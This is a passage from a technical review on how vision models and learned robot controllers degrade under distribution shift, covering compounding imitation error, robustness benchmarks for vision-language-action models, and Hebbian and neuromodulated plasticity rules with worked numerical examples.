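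Geirhos and colleagues argue that collecting more data does not remove shortcuts, because a larger collection usually has the same biases. For example, training a network on a million more photographs of cows on grass would not make it ignore the grass.

### Ordinary accuracy as a guide

For many shifts, accuracy on familiar data is a good guide to accuracy on shifted data, though the examples so far suggest otherwise. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on both familiar and shifted data. They converted both accuracies with the inverse of $\Phi$, the normal curve from the margin example, and plotted one against the other. The models fell close to a straight line, which explained 99.6% of the variation for a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, 99.0% for small photographs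 with artificial fog, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Larger training sets and longer training moved models along the line but not off it.

Being on the line does not mean being unaffected. In the simple theory that Miller and colleagues propose, a shift multiplies the distance between two classes by $\alpha$ and the spread within each class by $\gamma$, and

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ordinary accuracy})$$

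If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a model with 97.7% ordinary accuracy falls to 91.9% under the shift, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so their ranking doesn't change.

This is compatible with abrupt failure, because Miller and colleagues compare many models under one fixed shift, while Li and colleagues follow a few models as the shift grows. Models could keep the same ranking at every severity and still all collapse between one level and the next, so a straight-line fit across models at level 4 does not rule out a collapse at level 5.

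Pixel noise is one exception to the line. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 photographs, the line explained only 44% of the variation, but this rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as real photographs. Li and colleagues found their steepest drops with Gaussian noise and with low-light photographs, which also contained noise. Ordinary accuracy is known to be least informative for this kind of shift, so I would not assume from their results that fog or a new camera produces an equally sharp drop.

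Hospital data are a more worrying exception. Models that classified breast tissue slides with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital. *Accuracy on the Line* attributes most of the shift to differences in staining and imaging. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make accuracy at the new hospital more predictable, and heavily altering the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it.

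The relationship can also reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that models with higher ordinary accuracy can do worse under a shift when the training data is noisy and many input features are irrelevant to the task. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods that estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels. The methods failed on datasets with strong shortcuts but worked reasonably well on comparable subgroups without them, so an engineer can't count on such an estimate to reveal an unnoticed shortcut.

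### What large-scale pretraining has changed

Most current vision systems start from a network already trained on a very large collection of images. This *pretraining* usually raises accuracy on both familiar and shifted data, but whether it also changes the relationship between the two accuracies depends on the task. Miller and colleagues found that for satellite images, pretrained networks were further up the same line as networks without pretraining. For wildlife camera photographs, they followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet contains a greater variety of viewpoints than those photographs do.

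Much of the improvement comes from training data that already includes the shift. Web collections contain many blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so models trained on them have already been exposed to images somewhat similar to those in ImageNet-C, the standard corruption benchmark, and their accuracy on it falls only slightly as severity increases. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation for drawings and paintings. At least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million images were clearly such pictures, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. A version of CLIP trained on 57 million images, all natural photographs, did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings than the usual version.

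In their tests on noisy digits, Li and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a final classifier on clean digits. It matched a network trained from scratch on clean digits, but at the first level of noise its accuracy fell over 40 points more than the other network's. They suspect that this kind of noise was rare in CLIP's training data. Rotation is more common in photographs, and on strongly rotated digits the pretrained networks did much better than those trained from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, since the other network could adjust all its weights to digits. Even so, it shows that a pretrained model can do very well on a new task and still fail under a very mild shift.

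Newer models that answer questions about images show a similar unevenness. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine of them, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, under 133 kinds and degrees of distortion. On a benchmark that depends heavily on the image, most mild distortions lowered accuracy by at most one point, and severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6 on average. Mild glass blur, which shuffles nearby pixels, lowered it by 8.1. The worst distortions, which resampled or warped the image, reduced it by up to 34 points. For the model with the largest drop, this was 70% of what it gained from having the image at all. The researchers set the severity levels by eye, so "mild" blur and "severe" darkening are not on a common scale. But the results do show that an image can look nearly normal to a person and still cause a large drop in accuracy.

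Larger models are not reliably more robust within this range. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model had a larger worst-case drop than the 4-billion one (29.4 points against 26.3), though its average drop was slightly smaller. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that when researchers altered the images slightly, larger models changed more answers both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. These changes partly cancel out, so accuracy can look steadier than the model's answers are. Neither result establishes how the largest commercial models behave.

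In some recent tests, performance appears to decline gradually. In *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026), a pretrained model that labels every pixel of a photograph scored 82.3 with the lowest level of Gaussian noise and 47.5 with the highest. The paper calls this decline graded, but it reports scores for only three of the five noise levels, too few to rule out a sharp drop between two of them.

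Larger models also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on diverse examples in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. As the proportion of such examples rose, the models got better at avoiding kinds of shortcut they had not trained on, but worse on ordinary images.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. The best model averaged 67.5% accuracy over 16 classes, against 55.2% for the best human observer and 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The large improvement over the ResNet-50 is hard to explain by exposure to the test distortions, but accuracy still fell steeply as some distortions grew stronger. When photographs were rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures, a large CLIP-based model scored 89.0%, 71.9%, 35.8% and 14.3% at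 the first four levels, although the tile size only doubled between the first level and the third. Under a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the same model scored 90.7% at level 4 and 56.6% at level 5. The researchers tuned the levels to run from easy to nearly impossible, so the exact shape of these curves is partly their choice.

The mosaics left usable information in the photographs. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of the distortions raised the same model's accuracy from 35.8% to 88.7% at the third level, and from 14.3% to 69.6% at the fourth. Different weights could therefore have prevented much of the drop in accuracy, but a network that updates itself in use would have to find them without labels.

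## Why small errors become falls and crashes in control

A controller's actions help determine its next input, so one mistake can lead to another, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If a steering network turns slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from slightly too far left. If nobody drove there while collecting the training data, the network is less reliable on that image and may steer further off course. An error too small to notice can therefore end in a crash, even if nothing outside the car changes, because the controller's own actions cause the distribution shift.

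### Compounding error

Engineers often train controllers by *imitation learning*, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this breaks the usual assumption that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. A learned controller's actions affect the inputs it receives next, so its errors can compound.

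Suppose that in the situations the expert visits, the network chooses a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, and that each wrong step costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the controller somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps then costs $T - t + 1$, so the expected total is at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

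If mistakes did not affect later inputs, the expected cost would be only $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 0.1 over 100 steps, compared with about 5 in the worst case, and 0.2 over 200 steps, compared with about 20. Ross and Bagnell's bound likewise grows with the square of the task's length. They addressed this by training the learner over several rounds of interaction, so that the training data include situations its own actions lead to.

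This way of counting errors works for discrete actions, such as chess moves or words, but motor commands are continuous. If the expert turns the wheel by 10 degrees and the network turns it by 10.001, that counts as an error. Nearly every action is then an error, so $\epsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measured how far apart the actions are, and proved that the worst case is then exponential. Their main theorem makes assumptions that sound favourable to the learner. The expert and the physical system are smooth and have no randomness. The system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when the controller does nothing. But the learner does not know the system's dynamics, sees only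 $n$ demonstrations, and cannot practise. Its policy (the rule that turns a state into an action) must be smooth and have no memory, and any randomness in it must be the same in every state.

For some families of problems that meet these conditions, a learner can get its average error on the expert's own states down to about $\epsilon_n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for every learning algorithm that produces such a policy, at least one problem in the family has an expected extra cost in use of at least

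$$C \min\left\{1.05^H \epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{M L^2}\right\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steep the policy can be, and $M$ limits how curved it can be. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 for 100 steps and over 17,000 for 200. The second term caps the guaranteed cost, so the full factor applies only if the imitation error is very small.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Let $z$ be a deviation in a direction that the demonstrations never show, and let $a$ be the strength of the learned response to it. With one choice of the proof's parameters, $z$ becomes $(1.4 + a)z$ at the next step in the first system and $(a - 0.9)z$ in the second. The right response is $a = -1.4$ in the first system and $a = 0.9$ in the second, but the learner cannot identify the system from the demonstrations. The best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes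 the deviation 15% larger at each step in both systems, so an initial error grows a hundredfold in 33 steps. Applying no control at all would have been safe, but the demonstrations require a response in another direction, and copying that response cancels the interaction between the two directions that kept the first system stable.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on a simulated system of this kind. During ordinary imitation training, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error when the networks controlled the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settles by itself unless the controller destabilises it. An engineer who relied on the held-out error would have chosen a worse controller, whereas in image classification, ordinary accuracy is a good guide to accuracy under many shifts.

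If the system is unstable without control, like a robot balancing on two legs, the factor rises to $2^H$, again up to a cap. This result holds for every algorithm that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if its policy has memory. Both theorems concern specially constructed worst cases, so neither shows what a typical robot will do. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's path.

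### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Many robot controllers now use *action chunking*, in which the network predicts several actions from one observation and the robot carries them out before the next observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that long enough chunks remove the exponential growth of errors when the system is stable without feedback. While a chunk runs, the controller cannot make its errors worse by reacting to them, and the system's stability shrinks them. The total error over a task of any length is then at most a constant times the imitation error. The necessary chunk length depends only logarithmically on how steep the policy is and how strongly disturbances affect the system.

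The benefit comes from executing the chunk. A network that predicts eight actions but executes only the first before observing again is still subject to the exponential lower bound. In a simulation of a robot arm hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks greatly increased the success rate, while the number of actions the network had learned to predict mattered less.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller moves the hand to whatever position the network specifies, but legged robots often do not meet it. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. An unstable system amplifies any error that arises during a chunk because there is no feedback to correct it.

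For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations. They add random noise to the commands the expert sends to the robot but record the actions the expert intended, so the data show how the expert recovers from small pushes. They proved that training on an equal mixture of noisy and clean demonstrations keeps the total error within a factor proportional to the task's length, provided the system and the policies are smooth. In HalfCheetah, this worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. A network with fixed weights can therefore avoid much compounding error, but only for deviations similar to those in its data.

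### How long adaptation has

A one-dimensional example shows what happens beyond those deviations. Let $x$ be how far a robot leans from upright and $u$ the controller's push:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$$

Without control, the robot's lean $x$ grows by 20% per step. The trained policy gives $u = -0.7x$ when $|x|$ is at most 1, which halves the lean at every step. Outside that range it gives $u = 0$, much as a network might if it reverts to a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. If something knocks the robot to 0.9, the lean shrinks to 0.45, then 0.225, and the robot recovers. If a slightly harder knock takes it to 1.1, the lean grows to 1.32, then 1.58, and keeps growing until the robot falls.

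Now suppose the network eventually restores the right response, $u = -0.7x$, by changing its weights, but the motors limit $|u|$ to 1. With the motors at full strength, the next lean is $1.2x - 1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x$ is less than 5. No controller can bring the robot back from a lean greater than 5.

| Steps before the right response returns | Lean at that point | Further steps until the lean is within 1 |
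|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 6 | 3.28 | 5 |
| 8 | 4.73 | 15 |
| 9 | 5.68 | Never |

Adaptation therefore has eight steps. In general, if a lean of $x_0$ grows by a factor $a$ per step and the strongest push is $u_{\max}$, the number of steps available is the largest whole number below

$$\frac{\ln(x_{\max}/x_0)}{\ln a}, \qquad x_{\max} = \frac{u_{\max}}{a - 1}$$

Doubling the motor strength extends the limit only from eight steps to twelve, because the lean grows exponentially. If the lean grew by 50% per step instead of 20%, adaptation would have only one step in which to work. For a body that balances like an upside-down pendulum with its mass a metre above the ground, the lean grows by 20% about every 0.06 seconds once it is tipping, so eight steps last just under half a second.

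Updating the weights helps only if it corrects the response before the robot falls, and a small difference in learning speed can decide the outcome. Suppose the response outside the familiar range is $u = -kx$, where $k$ starts at 0 and learning raises it by 0.02 per step. The lean peaks at 3.08 and then shrinks. If learning raises $k$ by only 0.01 per step, the lean passes 5 at the eleventh step and the robot falls. Faster learning can also be unsafe, because if $k$ rose above 2.2, the robot would overcorrect and small leans would grow. Chunking leaves less time to learn, and a controller that executes eight actions between observations could use up all the available time in one chunk.

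This limit applies within a single run. If somebody can stand the robot up again, changes to the network's weights during the first fall may prevent a second. The network also has much more time to adapt to a motor that weakens over weeks than to a sudden push, provided the robot can still walk in the meantime. A report of successful adaptation is therefore easier to judge if we know how quickly the robot would have failed without it.

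### An aircraft at dusk

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) reports a failure of this kind in a flight simulator. A network called TaxiNet used images from an onboard camera to estimate an aircraft's distance from the centre line of the runway, and a conventional controller steered to reduce that distance. TaxiNet's training images all came from between 8 a.m. and noon. In tests between 5 p.m. and 10 p.m., the aircraft consistently failed to taxi down the runway after about 6:20 p.m. It also failed consistently when the researchers tilted the camera slightly, as if something had knocked it.

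The conventional controller failed because it was acting on wrong distances. It needed no retraining for the dark, since steering towards the centre line is correct at any time of day. Steering errors then change the images as well, and hangars can fill the view once the aircraft leaves the runway. TaxiNet is an early example, and evening images in its training set might well have prevented this failure. Luo and colleagues do not give a success rate for each time of day, so their result does not establish how abruptly performance fell.

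The main aim was to raise an alarm before the failure. A small network received an old image and a new one and guessed which was newer. If conditions had not changed, it could be right only half the time. A score that started at 1 was multiplied by about 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and the alarm went off when the score reached 100. This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1%. On average, the alarm came at 5:12 p.m., more than an hour before the failures became consistent.

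Each guess uses one image from a separate taxi run, and it takes at least 13 correct guesses for the score to reach 100. The alarm can therefore warn a fleet operator that evening conditions are becoming a problem, but it cannot rescue an aircraft that is already drifting. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this limit and intend the method for gradual shifts.

They also tested a real robot that floats on a granite table and has to dock in front of a printed target. After every run, they covered a little more of the target with a white strip. The alarm came at run 21, but the robot kept docking successfully until it failed at run 30. This was a single sequence of runs, so the nine-run margin may not be typical.

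### Robot models under disturbance

Newer robots often use *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Researchers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on altered versions of these tasks. Some changes affected what the robot saw, and others affected its physical situation.

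Changing the arm's starting pose was especially damaging. All ten models succeeded in between 76% and 98% of the original tasks, but in only 4% to 50% after this change. π0, for example, fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. The objects and the instruction stayed the same, but the arm started in a position that the demonstrations did not cover. Compounding errors put the arm in the same situation. New backgrounds did less harm to most models. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, fell from 97.1% to 92.4% with new backgrounds, but to 37.2% with new starting poses.

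When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. Changing how a model represents movement may help more with new starting poses. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to what it currently observes, instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 66.0% with new starting poses, compared with 46.2% for the best of the 2025 models. Overall scores have also risen. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scored 80.0% across all 10,030 altered tasks with no extra training on them, compared with 69.6% for the best unmodified model in 2025. The *RoboSeed* model still did considerably worse on the altered tasks than on the original ones, where it scored 96.8%.

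Some of these failures have little to do with feedback, because the robot arm heads for the wrong place from the start instead of making a small error that grows. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that success for OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero when the researchers moved objects more than 0.2 units. A newer model, π0.5, kept some success up to about 0.4. The arms reached for the place where the object had been in training, and in one test an arm grasped at that place even after the researchers had removed the object. This is a shortcut like those in image classification. Objects in the original tests barely move from their training positions, so repeating a remembered movement works nearly as well as locating the object.

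The most detailed evidence on severity comes from *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed runs and in 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with motion blur 5 pixels long, 28.6% at 9 pixels and 2.2% at 15. The decline is steep but spread across the whole range, so it is closer to graceful degradation than to abrupt failure.

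Robustness to one disturbance did not carry over to others. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success at all three levels of blur, but only 0.5% when it lost all data from its joint sensors. Four other models did about as well with none of this data as with a tenth of it missing, though still worse than normal. CogACT, for example, kept an average of about 71% of its normal success across the three levels of data loss. OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA failed almost completely when the instruction contained a single distracting clause, while the other five models kept 60% to 73% of their normal success.

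When commands took effect five steps late, the models kept only 16% to 45% of their normal success, although the images and instructions were unchanged. Delay also harmed every model more than losing up to a fifth of the commands. The leaning robot shows why delay can be harmful. If its correct response, $-0.7x$, arrives one step late, the robot still recovers. If it arrives two steps late, each push corrects for a lean that has since changed, and the robot sways back and forth in swings that grow by about 6% per step.

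Chen and colleagues recorded only whether each task succeeded, so their results do not separate errors that grew gradually from movements that were wrong from the start. The difference matters because adaptation takes time. An arm that misses a bowl can often stop and try again, which gives its weights many steps to adapt, while a robot that has started to fall must adapt before it can no longer recover.

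## How plasticity rules change weights, and how the rules are trained

Extra time to adapt helps a plastic network only if its weights change in a useful direction. A plasticity rule determines that direction, and engineers can write the rule by hand or find it by training. The simplest rule, Hebb's product rule, soon fails on its own because the weights grow without limit.

### Why Hebb's rule runs away

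Take a single connection with input $x$, weight $w$ and output $y = wx$, and a learning rate of 0.1. Hebb's rule gives

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,xy = (1 + 0.1\,x^2)\,w$$

If $x$ stays at 1, the weight grows by 10% at every step, so it is about 117 times larger after 50 steps. A larger weight produces a larger output, which in turn produces a larger change in the weight. *Learning with Delayed Synaptic Plasticity* (2019) describes the same loop for negative weights, which become ever more negative. Units with bounded outputs slow the growth but don't stop it. The output of a tanh unit never exceeds 1, so the weight eventually grows by almost 0.1 per step for as long as the input lasts. Reversing the sign of the update gives the anti-Hebbian rule, which shrinks the weight in this example to about 0.5% of its starting value in 50 steps.

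Oja's rule adds a term that pulls the weight back:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(xy - y^2 w)$$

The pull grows with the weight and with the square of the output. In the example, where $x = 1$ and $y = w$, the two terms cancel at $w = 1$. Starting from 0.1, the weight reaches 11.7 after 50 steps under Hebb's rule and just under 1 under Oja's. If a linear unit has many inputs, Oja's rule brings the length of its weight vector to 1 and turns the vector towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. The rule is still local, because it uses only the two activities and the weight.

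An even simpler remedy, as Tyulmankov notes, is to let every weight decay at a constant rate $\lambda$:

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \lambda)\,w + \eta\,xy$$

Decay does not always stop a weight from growing. With $\eta = \lambda = 0.1$, it exactly balances growth in the example when $x = 1$, but at $x = 2$ the weight grows by 30% per step. If the activities are bounded so that $xy$ never exceeds 1, the weight cannot grow beyond $\eta/\lambda$. But decay also erases what the network has learned whenever the units are silent. At a decay rate of 0.01, a weight then halves in 69 steps. Oja's rule avoids this because it leaves the weight unchanged when the output is zero.

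Some forgetting is useful, though. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) discusses the Hopfield network, a recurrent network that stores patterns with a Hebbian rule. A network with $n$ units can hold about $0.138n$ random patterns, and beyond that limit it can't recall any of them. A small weight decay removes old patterns fast enough to keep the network below the limit.

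Robot controllers often use a third remedy, which divides all the weights in a layer by the largest absolute weight in it:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow \frac{w_{ij}}{\max |W|}$$

Suppose a layer has weights of 1 and 0.5, and an update raises the first to 1.1. Dividing both weights by the larger one gives 1 and about 0.45, so the second connection weakens although its own update was zero. This step is not local, because rescaling each connection requires the largest weight in the layer. *Hebbian Crosstalk and Input Segregation* (2012) describes explicit normalization of this general kind as biologically less plausible but highly effective.

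In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) found that dividing the weights by the largest weight worked better for a simulated six-legged robot than subtracting the layer's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) reports that dividing by the largest weight also beat Oja's rule and a cap on the size of each update on the running robot HalfCheetah. A tight cap kept the network from learning much, and a loose one let the weights diverge. Oja's rule limited the weights, but they stayed large and kept changing a lot. These are all locomotion tasks, so the ranking may not hold for other tasks.

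### The ABCD rule and a broken sensor

Hebb's rule changes nothing unless both units are active. The ABCD rule is more flexible:

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(A \cdot \text{pre} \cdot \text{post} + B \cdot \text{pre} + C \cdot \text{post} + D)$$

"Pre" is the activity of the sending unit and "post" is that of the receiving unit. $A$ scales the product of the two activities (the Hebbian term), $B$ and $C$ each scale a term that depends on only one of them, and $D$ changes the weight even when both units are inactive. Each connection can have its own values of $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ and $\eta$.

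Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, $A = 1$, $B = C = 0$ and $D = -0.2$. If pre is 0.5 and post is 0.8, the update is $0.1 \times (0.4 - 0.2) = +0.02$. If the sensor supplying this input breaks and pre drops to 0, the update becomes $0.1 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.02$. After 50 steps with post unchanged, the weight is 2.0 lower than it would have been with a working sensor, even though the network received no error signal.

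This change does not help the robot, because a silent input contributes nothing whatever its weight. Any compensation has to come from other connections. For example, a unit that adds two sensor signals of 0.5, each through a weight of 0.8, has an output of 0.8. When one sensor fails, the output falls to 0.4. Under the rule above, the update to the intact connection falls from +0.02 to 0, so that connection stops strengthening when a larger weight is needed to restore the output.

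With $A = -1$ and $D = 0.4$ instead, the update before the failure is $0.1 \times (-0.4 + 0.4) = 0$. After the failure, it is $0.1 \times (-0.2 + 0.4) = +0.02$, so the intact connection strengthens and restores half of the lost output within 28 steps. Both rules use the same local information, and only their coefficients determine whether the response helps.

In this network, the helpful rule could make an intermittent sensor failure worse than a permanent one, because it also increases the weight of the silent connection. That weight grows by 0.04 per step and reaches 2.8 after 50 steps. If the sensor then starts working again, the output jumps to about 2.1, far above the original 0.8.

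### Evolving the coefficients

Choosing coefficients by hand is feasible for one unit but not for a whole controller. In *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, Najarro and Risi (2020) evolved the coefficients for a simulated racing car and a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's network had 12,288 connections with five coefficients each, or 61,440 coefficients in total. The plastic layers of the car's network had 456,640 coefficients.

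They used an *evolution strategy*, a search method that needs only a score for each candidate. In each generation, the algorithm adds random noise to the current coefficients to make a set of slightly different copies. Each copy then controls a robot for one lifetime of 1,000 steps. The network starts with small random weights, and the rule updates them at every step. At the end, the algorithm scores the copy by how far the robot walked, and it shifts the coefficients towards the copies that did well:

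$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(h_t + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $h_t$ holds all the coefficients, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise for copy $i$, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $F$ is the score and $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift. Suppose there is one coefficient, currently 0.5, and two copies with noise of +1 and −1. If $\sigma = 0.1$, the copies have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4. If they score 1.1 and 1.0, and $\alpha = 0.2$, the coefficient increases by $\frac{0.2}{2 \times 0.1} \times (1.1 - 1.0) = 0.1$. Najarro and Risi used 500 copies per generation for the robot and 200 for the car.

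The score guides this outer search, but the network never receives it. After training, the robot runs on the evolved rule alone.

An evolution strategy works even when nobody can calculate how a small change in a coefficient would affect the score, as is often the case with simulated collisions and footfalls. However, it needs a very large number of trials. Leung and colleagues used 1,024 copies over 500 generations, which comes to 256 million simulated steps if each copy runs for one lifetime of 500 steps per generation.

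The form of the rule also affects performance. In the car task, a rule with only the product term $A$ failed, while rules with more terms succeeded, as did a network with fixed weights. Najarro and Risi also evolved the starting weights along with the coefficients, but this did not speed up training, and one of three car runs stalled at a very low score.

The car's weights were kept between −1 and 1, but the walking robot's weights were unbounded. Tanh units limit the size of each update, so the robot's weights could not grow exponentially. They could still drift steadily, so a network that scores well over 1,000 steps might fail after a day of walking.

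### Training plasticity by backpropagation

Miconi, Clune and Stanley (2018), in *Differentiable plasticity*, gave every connection a fixed part and a plastic part:

$$\text{effective weight} = w_{ij} + \alpha_{ij}\,\text{Hebb}_{ij}(t)$$

The trace $\text{Hebb}_{ij}$ starts each lifetime at zero and keeps a running average of the product of the two neurons' activities. The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ scales the trace's contribution to the connection's weight. In a network of tanh units the trace stays between −1 and 1, so the total weight of a connection with $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$ stays between 0.2 and 0.8. Training therefore sets a limit on how far experience can move each weight, whereas the ABCD rule by itself has no such limit.

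The trace follows a smooth formula, so backpropagation (the standard way of calculating gradients in a network) can find how each $w$ and $\alpha$ affected the final error over a whole lifetime. One lifetime then gives a direction of improvement for every parameter, whereas an evolution strategy estimates that direction from hundreds of scores. But backpropagation requires the computer to store the network's activity at every step of the lifetime. For tasks with a reward instead of an error, such as a maze task, Miconi and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the gradient from the rewards.

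In their main test, the network saw five random 1,000-bit patterns three times each, then had to complete one of them from half its bits. After about 200 training episodes, it got fewer than 1% of the bits wrong. The researchers could not train an LSTM, a recurrent network with built-in memory cells and fixed weights, to do this. On a much easier version with two 50-bit patterns, an LSTM with 2,050 units needed about 500,000 episodes to learn the task imperfectly, while a plastic network with 51 units needed about 2,000.

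This task especially suited plasticity, because Hopfield networks had stored patterns in much the same way since 1982. The advantage disappeared on Omniglot, a test in which a network sees one example each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters and then classifies a new example of one of them. The plastic network scored 98.3%, compared with 99.1% for SNAIL, which keeps its weights fixed and processes the examples as a sequence. However, the plastic network had only 320 plastic connections.

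The separate $\alpha$ for each connection was important. In the maze, networks with a single shared $\alpha$ settled at a low level of reward, as did networks with no plasticity.

### What a local rule lacks

After meta-training, neither an ABCD rule nor a Hebbian trace uses a reward or target to check whether the last weight change improved the network's behaviour. If a change makes a robot walk worse but leaves the activity of the two connected neurons the same, the next update will move the weight in the same direction again. A gradient step would instead depend on how the weight affected the error.

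Shervani-Tabar, Mirhoseini and Rosenbaum (2025) combine plasticity and gradient updates in *Oja's plasticity rule overcomes challenges of training neural networks under biological constraints*. They trained networks on 5,000 handwritten digits, one at a time, with and without an Oja term added to each gradient step. The extra term clearly improved a ten-layer network and slightly harmed a five-layer one. In the ten-layer network, it kept signals from fading between layers, while the gradient still determined the direction of learning.

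Sensors can partly make up for the missing reward. The inputs to Najarro and Risi's walking robot included its own velocity, so evolution could in principle find a rule that responds when the robot slows down. But evolution would select a response that helped in the training lifetimes, and that response might be wrong for damage that never occurred in them.

### Neuromodulation

In brains, chemicals such as dopamine affect how readily synapses change, a process called *neuromodulation*. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) built a version of it in *Backpropamine* by giving the network an extra output, $M(t)$, in place of the fixed learning rate:

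$$\text{Hebb}_{ij} \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\text{Hebb}_{ij} + M(t)\,x_i x_j\big)$$

The update is Hebbian when $M$ is positive and anti-Hebbian when $M$ is negative, and the trace does not change when $M$ is zero. The clip limits values to between −1 and 1, and it worked at least as well as Oja's rule or decay on the tasks tested. The network also receives the previous step's reward as an input, so training can make $M$ depend on success.

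Rewards often arrive after the activity that earned them has passed. A second version therefore keeps an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of which connections were recently active, and $M$ determines whether that record becomes a lasting change. Suppose two units are fully active together for one step and the trace rate is 0.1. The record starts at 0.1 and fades to 0.035 ten steps later. If $M$ is then 1, the connection's Hebbian trace rises by 0.035, and if $M$ is −1, it falls by the same amount.

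To test this, Miconi and colleagues showed networks pairs of random cues and rewarded them for reporting whether a target cue was in the pair. The target changed in every episode, so the networks had to discover it from the rewards. Both neuromodulated versions learned the task. Plastic networks without neuromodulation failed, and so did ordinary recurrent networks, even though they also received the reward as an input. The recurrent networks were simple, with 200 units, so a better design with fixed weights might still learn the task.

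### AutoHebb

A more recent design puts the decision about when to learn into a separate network. In *AutoHebb*, Levine, van Dijk and Kay (2026) combine a main network, which answers questions, with a small control network. After each answer, the control network receives the main network's last hidden activity and a feedback signal, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It outputs a single number $m$, which scales the update of every plastic weight:

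$$P \leftarrow \lambda P + \eta\, m\, (\text{post} \times \text{pre})$$

As in differentiable plasticity, each connection also has a fixed weight and a trained coefficient that scales its plastic weight. Gradient descent trains all the fixed parts over up to 100,000 episodes. The plastic weights start each episode at zero.

The tasks test inference from a few examples. In the ranking task, eight random items have a hidden order. The network compares only neighbouring items during 20 training trials, and then has to compare items never shown together. In the grouping task, it has to infer which items belong together. Levine and colleagues compared AutoHebb with at least eight other methods, including an ABCD rule, on each task. The scores below are the percentage of inferred pairs the network got right, where guessing gives 50%.

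| Test | AutoHebb, two control networks | AutoHebb, one control network | ABCD rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 98.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 |
| Joining two rankings after seeing one linking pair | 97.6 | 91.8 | 83.8 |
| Grouping | 93.3 | 94.5 | 84.4 |
| Placing a new item in a known group | 83.7 | 86.2 | 57.1 |
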